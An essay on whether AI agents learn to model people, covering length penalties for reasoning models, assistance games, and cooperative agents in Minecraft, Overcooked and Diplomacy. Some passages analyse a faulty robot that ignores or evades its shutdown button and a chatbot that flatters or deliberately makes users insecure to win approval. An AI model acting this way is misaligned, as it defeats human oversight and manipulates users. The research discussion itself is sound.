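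Arora and Zanette penalised length only in correct answers, and compared each one with the other correct answers to the same question, so a long solution to a hard problem wasn't penalised for being longer than a short solution to an easy one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter R1 model for 100 steps on 3,200 maths problems. With a mild penalty, its average output on MATH fell by 30 per cent, from about 4,000 to 2,800 tokens, while accuracy fell by about 1 per cent from roughly 93 per cent. The model produced about 40 per cent more correct answers per token. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems, it used about half as many tokens with similar accuracy. The heaviest penalty they tried reduced accuracy more.

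They also found that a routine step in GRPO can make a small length penalty as strong as a large one. GRPO normally divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. If every answer to a question is correct, the rewards differ only because of the length penalty, so reducing the penalty reduces the spread by the same proportion, and the division cancels the reduction. In their test, answer length fell quickly, and accuracy fell with it.

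Later methods shortened answers with less loss of accuracy. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, penalized extra tokens more heavily on questions that the model usually got right, and halved the model's average token use without a significant loss of performance. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) simply cut answers off at a maximum length, and attributes earlier losses of accuracy to poor training methods. With better methods, output fell by over 70 per cent, and accuracy was higher than that of all the earlier models used for comparison. These results suggest that much of the original reasoning was unnecessary, and that the models kept producing it until training discouraged long answers.

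Arora and Zanette found a partial exception to this pattern. When they set the length penalty to zero, training still shortened the model's answers to MATH and AIME problems. They suggest this happened because the model had only imitated R1's outputs and had never gone through reinforcement learning itself, or because the training problems were too easy. Another possible reason is that if a model's wrong answers are usually longer than its correct ones, rewarding correctness alone will tend to shorten its answers. The shorter answers would then be a side effect of making fewer mistakes.

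### Cheaper models in late 2026

By 2026, AI companies were competing heavily on cost. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) reports that developers were pursuing savings as much as gains in intelligence. In July, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 as designed to do more work with far fewer tokens, according to *AI 競賽進入「省錢」時代，各家新模型拚成本效率* (TechNews, 2026).

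Current models also vary how much they reason. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, adapts its thinking to the task, and users can't turn that thinking off. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* lists the model's default effort setting as "high". OpenAI's models have effort settings too. The length of an answer can therefore depend on the question, what the model learned in training and the setting a person chooses.

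DeepSeek's engineers had already tried to influence answer length in R1, the successor to R1-Zero. They used sample solutions to keep the working concise in training examples of simple sums. Guo and colleagues report that R1 uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones, though it still reasons too much about some simple questions.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results with fewer output tokens. On OpenAI's own test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra and wrote 22 per cent fewer tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

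Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that the average cost per task on an index run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis also fell by 36 per cent, from $6.24 to $4.00, while the score rose from about 57 to 62. But OpenAI had cut its prices for input and output tokens by 20 per cent, and its price for cached input, which the system has already processed once, by 60 per cent. A 20 per cent price cut alone would have reduced the cost to $4.99. The rest of the fall came from some combination of lower token use and cheaper cached input. A pricing decision can therefore reduce a customer's bill considerably without any change in how the model works.

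On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, OpenAI reports that the new model cost less than a third as much per task as its predecessor. Even the 60 per cent price cut, applied to every token, would have left the cost at 40 per cent of the old figure, so if OpenAI used its list prices, the new model must also have used fewer tokens on this test. A lower effort setting could account for some of that reduction.

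Using fewer tokens is an improvement only if the model still finishes the job. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports early testers' complaints that the GPT-6.2 models sometimes stopped before a task was complete and at other times got stuck in unproductive loops. OpenAI thought some of the reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. The complaints don't show that the effort to save tokens caused the early stopping, but too large a penalty for length could have that effect.

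All of these savings could come from training targets, better methods, effort settings and price cuts, even if the model itself has no preference for economy. Evidence of such a preference would have to come from a model whose training never penalized length and whose user set no limit, but which still stopped once it had a reliable answer. R1-Zero came close to meeting those two conditions, apart from its cap on length, and its answers grew longer during training.

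## An assistant that does not know what its user wants

The case for understanding people depends on the value of information, which is how much better an agent can expect to do with a piece of information than without it.

Suppose an assistant has to book a journey. It is 70 per cent sure that its user wants the train, and thinks that otherwise she wants the bus. A right booking is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth 0. If the assistant acts now, it should book the train, which has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it asks first and she answers correctly, it is certain to get 10. Her answer is therefore worth 10 − 7 = 3, so the assistant should ask if the drawbacks of asking, including her irritation at the interruption, amount to less than 3.

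The answer is worth less if the assistant is already confident. If it is 95 per cent sure, it gains only 0.5 by asking. An assistant that knows its user well should therefore ask her fewer questions, although its goal is the same.

If the assistant's goal is instead to buy the cheapest ticket, it will buy the same ticket whatever she says. Learning what she wants would not help it, so it would do better to spend the time comparing fares.

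### What free evidence is worth

People don't always answer correctly. Suppose the user tends to reply before checking her diary, so her answer is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever ticket she needs. The table shows how much each combination of answer and booking adds to the expected value. Each figure is the chance that she gives that answer and the booking is right, multiplied by 10.

| | Book the train | Book the bus |
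|---|---|---|
| She answers "train" | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| She answers "bus" | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Total | 7.0 | 3.0 |

An assistant that doesn't ask has to choose one column, and the better column gives 7. An assistant that asks can choose the better figure in each row, which gives 5.6 + 2.4 = 8, so the unreliable answer is worth 1. If she were right only 60 per cent of the time, the figures in the "bus" row would be 2.8 and 1.8, and the assistant should book the train whatever she said. Her answer would then be worth nothing, but it wouldn't lower the assistant's expected result.

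This is an example of Good's theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, restates the proof, which compares the same two ways of reading the table:

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

Here k stands for a possible piece of evidence, j for a possible act, and g(k, j) for the figure in row k and column j. Choosing the best figure in each row can't give less than choosing one column for all the rows. It gives more if there is any chance that the evidence will change the decision. Others saw this before Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) credits an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

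The theorem assumes that the evidence is free and that gathering it doesn't change the situation. Skyrms illustrates the second assumption with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks whether he is sure it's dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. The theorem also assumes the agent is certain that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the best act.

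Learning the answer must also not make any of the options worse. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who learns who the villain is before choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Without knowing, she would have enjoyed the novel more, but now she picks the biography. Bostrom adds that the usual models assume other agents can't see into the agent's mind, which rules out cases like Gallow's paperclip predictor.

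An assistant can easily violate these assumptions. Reading its user's private letters to find out which ticket she wants saves her a question, but she may object to that far more than to a wrong booking. Even asking her can change the situation, since a person who hadn't thought about the bus may consider it once the assistant mentions it.

The theorem also concerns what an agent expects, given its own beliefs. Suppose the assistant believes that its user's answers are right 95 per cent of the time, when they are right only 60 per cent of the time. It will follow her answer and make the right booking 60 per cent of the time, but it would have been right 70 per cent of the time without asking. To benefit from what people say, a machine needs a reasonably accurate idea of how their words relate to their wishes.

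### Assistance games

Designers can make a user's wishes worth knowing by making them the machine's objective. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game between a human and a robot, which later writers call an assistance game. It has four steps:

1. Chance picks the human's preferences, θ, from a known range of possibilities. The human sees θ, but the robot doesn't.
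2. The human and the robot both observe the state of the world, and each chooses an action.
3. They earn the same reward, which depends on θ, and each sees what the other did.
4. The world moves to a new state, and they repeat the last two steps.

The robot learns about the human's tastes without adopting them. If it sees that someone wants coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for that person, not to want coffee itself. Its objective stays the same, and the robot gets better at achieving it as it learns more about θ.

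In one of their examples, the human and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, her own work is worth only 1.00, but the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 from her own work and gains 3.2 from the robot's. Both of them therefore do better if she acts in a way that teaches the robot than if she acts as if it weren't there.

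How the robot should interpret an action depends on what the human would have done if she had different preferences. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this a distinctive feature of assistance games. Two paperclips are weak evidence of a strong preference if the person who made them ignores the robot, and better evidence if she is trying to teach it. The robot therefore needs to model how the person behaves as well as what she wants. In the version of the game in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the robot also has to infer how rational the person is.

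The designers of such a robot specified only its objective, not its understanding of people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward gives the robot a reason to learn without anyone writing learning into its objective. A robot that plays the game well learns about θ as a means to its goal, just as the chess robot speeds up its code. Nearly any goal gives a machine some use for faster code, but this robot has a use for the human's wishes because its designers made them its goal. The example therefore supports the claim for machines that people build to serve them in this way, but gives little support for extending it to "any" machine.

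### Learning to help in Minecraft

Even a machine with the right objective may not learn to understand its user. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. A human player and an assistant build a house from a plan that only the human can see. Both earn a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

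They first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn from the shared reward alone. Working with a simulated human, the basic version built none of the house on average. Most of its early attempts to place or break a block were mistakes, so it learned to do almost nothing. With extra incentives to place the right blocks, it built only about 7 per cent of the house.

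The paper's method, AssistanceZero, also trains the network to predict the design of the house and the human's next action, and uses these predictions to plan ahead. This assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the number of blocks the simulated human had to place or break from 200 to 158.

Understanding the human's plan would have helped both assistants, but a useful understanding developed only when the designers made prediction a separate training target. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the goal and act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy reward. More training or a better method might have produced a model of the human without a separate target. Still, the experiment is a clear case in which ordinary training on the objective didn't produce a trait that would have been useful.

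The choice of simulated human also mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models of human behaviour with recordings of five people building houses. Some models chose actions to maximise reward, some imitated the recordings, and some combined imitation with planning.

| Builder, working alone | House finished after 3 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising model (AlphaZero) | 82 per cent | 100 per cent |
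| Imitation model | 9 per cent | 71 per cent |
| Imitation with planning | 26 per cent | 91 per cent |
| Real people | 25 per cent | 95 per cent |

The reward-maximising model was much faster than any real person and predicted people's actions badly. An assistant built around that model would misread its user's ordinary slowness and mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained their final assistant with a model that combined imitation and planning, and tested the assistant with people. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that helper. They particularly liked that it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

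Any assistant also faces limits on what it can learn efficiently. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game that a human and an assistant repeat many times, each learning from experience. Their algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. This limit applies to the worst case, and many actual games may be easier. Their method relies on the human changing strategy only rarely, so that the assistant has time to work out what her actions mean.

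### When the model of the person is wrong

An assistance game works as intended only if the machine's model of the person is roughly right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this with a single programming error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, which would make the robot value the risky action at 54 when θ is 1.

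| | Risky action if θ = 0 | Risky action if θ = 1 | Safe action | Value of learning θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct robot | 2 | −50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Faulty robot | 2 | 54 | 1 | 0 |

A correct robot that doesn't know θ takes the safe action and gets 1. If it learns θ, it can take the risky action when θ is 0, which raises its average to 1.5. The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so it calculates that it gains nothing by learning what the human wants. The error has the same effect as giving the travel assistant the goal of buying the cheapest ticket.

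In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The loss is 50 in each of these cases, which averages to 2.5 overall. The human can't make up for this, because no other outcome is worth more than 2. A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it, since the faulty robot expects to do better by carrying on. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey, the human can achieve an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot then has a reason to avoid the state in which the button works, if it can.

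Defenders of assistance games have several replies. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) looked at wrong models a few months before Carey. It considers a robot that can choose whether to follow a human's orders. A robot that works out what the human wants does better than one that obeys blindly if its model is correct and the human sometimes gives bad orders, but it can do worse if its model is wrong.

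They found that a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about obeys less often than it should, while one whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more often. They therefore recommend a model that includes too much rather than too little. They also suggest a way for the robot to check whether its model is missing something. A robot that uses a certain simple method of estimating preferences should nearly always follow the first order it receives. If it would disobey that order, its model is probably incomplete, and it should defer to the human.

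A check of this kind might catch the fault in Carey's example. If the human orders the safe action, the faulty robot can explain the order only as a mistake, because its model always rates the risky action as better. But Carey replies that a system that guards against some kinds of error will still be vulnerable to the others. He would rather rely on one small, verified part of the program than on a complete and correct model of what people value.

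Other researchers have relaxed the assumptions about people. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that doesn't require the human to be rational, and the Minecraft assistant learned from recordings of people playing. These changes make a bad model of the human less likely but can't rule one out. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should, but the proof still assumes, among other things, that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed.

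The objection also affects the claim about self-improving machines, because a machine looks for information only about questions that are open and relevant under its model. If the model is wrong about which questions those are, the machine may become more capable without finding a reason to correct its view of the people it serves.

### Wishes and triggers

Most chatbots don't play assistance games. Their developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce replies that people rate highly. A high rating is evidence that the reply satisfied the person, but it can have other causes.

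Suppose a chatbot's objective is to win its users' approval, and it can give a plain reply or a flattering one. Plain replies win approval from 60 per cent of all users. Half the users are insecure, and flattery wins approval from 90 per cent of them but only 40 per cent of the rest.

| Policy | Insecure users | Other users | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replies for everyone | 60 per cent | 60 per cent | 60 per cent |
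| Flattery for everyone | 90 per cent | 40 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Flattery for insecure users only | 90 per cent | 60 per cent | 75 per cent |

A chatbot that can't tell its users apart does best by flattering everyone, which averages 65 per cent. If it can tell them apart, it reaches 75 per cent, so knowing who is insecure is worth 10 percentage points. The same formula gave the answer about the train a value of 3. Unlike the travel assistant, though, the chatbot has learned what makes its users click a button rather than what they want.

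Both machines have models of humans, and both could be said to understand what motivates people. In everyday use, wishes and triggers overlap, because people usually approve of a reply that gives them what they wanted. They diverge when, for example, an insecure user shows the chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. She wants the business to succeed, but she also enjoys praise. An assistant whose objective is the success of the business should point out the flaw whether or not she is insecure. Knowing that she is insecure then helps only if it affects how the assistant should word the criticism.

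Laidlaw and colleagues give a similar contrast for coding assistants. An assistant whose objective is the user's approval gains nothing by finding a bug that the user will never notice, but one whose objective is to pass tests the user can't see has a reason to look for it. They also argue that rating replies one at a time discourages a chatbot from asking questions. A question may lead to a much better answer later in the conversation, but a person who rates only the question sees no answer. Training can therefore fail to reward a chatbot for finding out what its user wants, even when knowing would help it a lot.

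These figures describe only what an ideal approval-seeker would do. Experiments are needed to find out whether chatbots trained on user approval learn to pick out susceptible users.

### Knowing a person's state and changing it

A machine that benefits from knowing whether someone is insecure doesn't necessarily benefit from making them insecure. Tom Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to separate these two incentives. The diagrams represent the agent's decision, the events that matter to it and its utility as points joined by arrows. An arrow into the decision means the agent observes something before it acts, and every other arrow means one thing affects another.

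An agent has an incentive to know something if adding an arrow from that thing to the decision raises the agent's best expected utility. For the agent to have an incentive to change something, a path of arrows must run from the decision, through that thing, to the agent's utility.

In a single exchange with the chatbot, the diagram is simple:

user's insecurity → approval ← reply

Adding an arrow from the user's insecurity to the reply raises the best average from 65 to 75 per cent, so the chatbot has an incentive to know about the insecurity. It has no incentive to change the insecurity, because no arrow runs from the reply to the insecurity.

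Over many conversations, the diagram has another path:

reply today → user's insecurity next week → approval next week

A secure user approves of the chatbot's best reply 60 per cent of the time and an insecure one 90 per cent of the time, so making a secure user insecure raises approval of every later reply by 30 points. Suppose an undermining remark lowers approval by 20 points today and has an even chance of making the user insecure. It then raises approval of each later reply by an average of 15 points, so the expected gain exceeds the loss by the second later reply. This incentive exists only if the objective counts later approval. Training that rates each reply separately removes it, but a company that also rewarded its chatbot for keeping users over several months could restore it.

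The same pattern can occur with a shared goal. At one stage Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the Minecraft assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might earn more reward if it prevented the human from building and placed the blocks itself. With the fully shared reward, blocking a correct move by the human would reduce the assistant's reward as much as the human's.

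Assistance games avoid giving the assistant an incentive to change people's wishes, mostly by assuming that it can't. In the original game, the person's preferences, θ, never change. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let them change from round to round, but fix the whole sequence before the game begins, so the assistant can't affect it. They prove that learning the best strategy has fundamental limits if preferences can respond to earlier rounds.

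In practice, an assistant can change what its user wants. A travel assistant that earns a reward of 10 whenever the booking matches what its user wants on the day could book the bus and then talk her into wanting it. Scoring the assistant by what she wanted at the start would remove this incentive, but it would also penalise the assistant for accepting a sincere change of mind. So a machine may have a strong incentive to understand people's motives and an equally strong one to alter them, depending on how its objective treats changes in what they want.

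### Curiosity and the word "drive"

In all of these examples, learning about people results from a calculation. Humans often start learning about others out of curiosity, which can lead them to investigate before they know whether the answer will be useful. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence wouldn't need this emotion, because it could estimate the value of information and act on that estimate.

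One objection is that nobody can calculate the value of a discovery they don't expect. A person who notices an odd patch of soil might dig there out of curiosity and find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a machine could study past cases in which idle investigation paid off and base a policy on them. It might always look into a strange noise, but dig up discoloured soil only when digging takes little effort. An assistant could similarly learn that asking a new user a few open questions often turns up something useful, even if it can't predict what.

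They add that a machine with no taste for discovery would have no reason to give itself one. They compare doing so to taking a drug that makes people delighted whenever they open a car door. Drivers already open car doors when they need to, and the drug might lead them to stand in the car park opening and closing the door. Even a machine that began with something like curiosity might replace it with a calculation that wasted less effort.

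This last step is less certain than the rest. Estimating the value of every possible question takes time and computation, as the unreliable answers about the train suggest. A simple habit, such as always confirming a booking, might use fewer resources than working out each time whether to ask, so a machine that seeks efficiency could have good reason to keep the habit. Yudkowsky and Soares call the pure calculation only "most likely". They also allow that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

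Their argument counts against calling the understanding of people a drive, even in Omohundro's modest sense of a tendency that is present unless something counteracts it. An assistant that only has to buy the cheapest ticket lacks an interest in its user's wishes because they make no difference to the goal, not because something counteracts that interest. "Drive" fits better if training has turned an interest in people into a habit or a goal of its own. Such an assistant might keep asking its user how she preferred to travel after she had told it to buy the cheapest ticket regardless.

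## Game-playing systems with and without a model of people

For some goals, a machine has no use for a model of the people it deals with, even when they are trying to beat it. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi at a superhuman level without studying any human games. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo had started from databases of human games. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go by playing itself.

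*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of each game and at first played random moves against itself. For each position, its neural network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. These outputs guide a search through possible continuations, which chooses the move. Training then brings the network's estimates closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and the improved network plays the next games.

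In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. During training, it also came to play all 12 of the most popular human openings. It had no information about what people play, so it presumably played them because they are good.

### Why an opponent's motives don't matter

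Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, which means that one side's gain is the other side's loss. In a finite game of this kind, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result. If x is the player's strategy, y is the opponent's and u is the player's expected result, the guaranteed result is

v = maxₓ min_y u(x, y)

The player assumes that the opponent will make the most damaging reply to each strategy, and picks the strategy for which that reply does the least damage. This guarantees the player an average of at least v against every opposing strategy y. The opponent's motives can affect only y, so the guarantee holds whether the opponent plays for money, for fun or to lose on purpose.

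In rock, paper, scissors, the safe strategy is to play each option a third of the time. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, this strategy averages 0 against anyone, even an opponent who plays rock half the time and the other two options a quarter of the time each. A player who knew about this habit could play paper every time, win half the games, lose a quarter and average 0.25. A model of the opponent therefore helps a player who wants to win as much as possible from a particular weak opponent, but a player who only wants to avoid losing on average doesn't need one.

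AlphaZero never had a weak human opponent to exploit in training. It predicts its opponent's moves as if the opponent were a copy of itself. It only approximates the safe strategy, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it, though its result against Stockfish suggests the approximation is good.

### Cooperation in Overcooked

Expecting perfect play is riskier with a partner than with an opponent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games. In the competitive game, the AI picks a branch where it scores 3 against a perfect opponent and 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it picks a branch where the two players earn 8 together if the human plays perfectly, but only 1, the worst result in the game, if the human makes a mistake.

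Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained with and without a model of people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and trained a network to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to train three kinds of agent. One practised with copies of itself, another within a small population of AI agents, and the third mainly with the network that imitated people.

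The agents that had met only other AIs scored very well with each other and much worse with a simulated human built from a separate set of recordings. The agent that had practised with the human model did far better with it. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people and paired each with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agent that had practised with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01).

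The evidence from real people is weaker than that from simulation. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 recordings, in many of which participants seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooking. With the uncooperative players included, the advantage over the self-play agent just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). People also learned to work around an agent's odd habits, which the simulated human couldn't do.

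The self-play agents in effect treated their partners as copies of themselves, so they predicted human moves poorly. In one kitchen they used only one of the two pots, so an agent might wait for the human to serve a soup while the human filled the other pot. In another, they expected everyone to walk round the counter in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

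A model of humans would have helped these agents play with people, but it would not have increased their reward in training, where the partner was always another AI. The third agent had a reason to learn how people play because its designers included an imitation of people in its training. The designers chose the source of this knowledge, and training taught the agent to use it. The imitation also had to be reasonably accurate. An agent that planned its moves around one imitation model and then worked with the other often got stuck in loops and earned little or no reward.

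Predicting someone's moves is also easier than understanding why they make them. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) uses a version of Overcooked with onions and tomatoes, and describes a hypothetical player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent trained with a varied population of AI partners ignored this preference and made the tomato soup worthless by adding onions. Its training partners had differed in strategy and skill, but all had played for the highest score, so it had never played with one that had other preferences. The paper recommends adding partners with different preferences, even if those preferences lower the score.

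### Allies in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy allows a cleaner comparison, because the same training method can be applied to a competitive two-player version and to the partly cooperative full game. In the full game, seven players move simultaneously and compete for 34 supply centres. A unit can support another player's unit, so a player without allies rarely does well. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied a version without conversation. They describe an earlier program, DORA, which learned from self-play without human data. It was superhuman in the two-player version but did badly in the full game when the other six players behaved like people, because it had learned conventions for cooperating that human players don't share.

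Their own program, Diplodocus, also learned from self-play, but with a penalty for unusual play. Each player in its training games maximised

expected score − λ × (distance from human play)

where a network that imitates human games supplies the standard of human play. If λ is large, the player behaves much as people do, and if λ is small, it mostly plays for the score. Diplodocus treats the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, while playing with a low λ itself. It therefore expects people to follow their interests up to a point and their habits the rest of the time. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores of anyone who played more than two games.

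Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, plays the version in which players negotiate in private messages before each move. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how it decides what to write:

1. It predicts what every player will do from the board and the conversations so far, taking into account how good each move would be for that player and how often people make it.
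2. It chooses its own move. From the moves its partner is likely to make, it picks the one that would benefit Cicero most.
3. A language model, which has learned from the messages in about 40,000 human games, writes a message that fits both moves.
4. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or give away too much.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game.

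Cicero needed a model of people, but its designers built that model in. They supplied the human games, gave the program a separate step for predicting other players, and penalised it in self-play for straying too far from human behaviour. The model was also fairly narrow, because the rules of Diplomacy define what every player is trying to win. Cicero had to work out its partners' plans and whether they would keep their word, but not what they fundamentally wanted.

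Later tests suggest that Cicero's grasp of people contributed less to its success than the league results imply. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on two dozen games between Cicero and people, with over 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed the people but had difficulty with deception and persuasion, and the paper concludes that it relied on strategy. Predicting where an ally will move an army is apparently enough to win many games, and it requires much less knowledge of the ally than changing the ally's mind would.

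### Self-play in billions of kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had trained a separate agent for each kitchen. They suggested that a single agent trained in many different kitchens might have to learn more general ways of cooperating, so self-play might be enough. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025).

In a simple grid game, two agents start on opposite sides and earn a reward if they go to different green squares, one at the top and one at the bottom. Two copies that practise together can settle on a fixed rule, such as "red goes up and blue goes down". This rule works perfectly between them but fails when one of them meets a partner with the opposite rule. If the squares and starting positions change in every round, no such rule works for long. An agent trained this way scored 0.931 with partners it had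 never met, on a layout it had never seen, where the best possible score was about 0.955.

The cross-environment agents for Overcooked trained in self-play for 3 billion steps, without human data, in kitchens made by a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different ones. Eighty people then played with these agents and several others in two of the hardest original kitchens. Most of the other agents had trained in those kitchens, while the cross-environment agents had never seen them. The cross-environment agents still scored higher than agents trained with a varied population of partners, but lower than agents from a method called E3T, which trains a separate network to predict the partner's actions.

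People nevertheless preferred the cross-environment agents, rating them the most adaptable and the least frustrating. These agents also bumped into people less often than any of the others did. Jha and colleagues think this may have reduced the score, because the agents gave way even to people who were playing badly.

The experiment shows that a machine can learn to work well with people without any data about people, but it doesn't show whether the agents had a model of people. Keeping out of a partner's way helps with nearly any partner, so an agent can learn to do it without representing anything specific to humans. Agents without a memory of earlier moves failed to learn or adapt effectively, which suggests that the successful agents may have tracked their partners to some extent. But an agent could also use its memory to track its own progress. A direct test would check whether the network's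 internal state predicts the partner's next move, and whether it predicts people's moves better than the internal state of an ordinary self-play agent does.

Even a good result on that test would be little evidence that an agent understands human motives, because both cooks in these kitchens want the same soup. An agent that steps aside for its partner could still put onions in the tomato soup of someone who dislikes onions.

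Tasks that require language are harder to learn without people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues point out that agents inventing their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English. Starting with a language model, which has already learned from human text, avoids this problem. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) reports that language models negotiated better with people after practising with copies of themselves, mainly because they reached agreement more often. Even after this practice, only 38 per cent of cooperative games with people ended in a result that neither side could improve on without making the other worse off.

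### What a capable agent must know about its world

All these experiments concern particular games. The theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) is much more general and comes closest to proving that a capable machine has to model the people around it.

The theorem describes an agent that accepts many different goals, each made up of one or more steps. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent chooses can work out how its environment responds to its actions. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, the error in the estimate is at most

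√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with a probability of 50 per cent, a perfect agent that can handle goals of 51 steps gives an estimate of that probability within 10 percentage points. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one gives an equally accurate estimate if it can handle goals of 101 steps.

The proof works by offering the agent choices between incompatible goals. Suppose a repair robot can telephone an engineer. To find out how often she answers, we offer the robot a choice between two goals, "she answers at most 30 of the next 100 calls" and "she answers more than 30". A competent robot chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. If we raise the threshold of 30 until the robot's choice changes, the threshold at that point is roughly the number of calls she answers out of 100. The robot's choices must therefore contain that information, however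 its makers trained it.

An agent can't have this kind of competence without a world model, so training that produces the competence also produces the model, even if no one asked for it. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent doesn't need to learn these probabilities to be perfect at goals that concern only the immediate result of its next action. Imperfect agents also don't need to learn about very rare events. The theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan.

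In one of their examples, a robot can either repair a broken machine or find an engineer and alert her. To choose well, the robot needs some idea of how likely it is to find an engineer, so people are part of its world. That likelihood depends on people's behaviour, but the robot may not need to know their motives.

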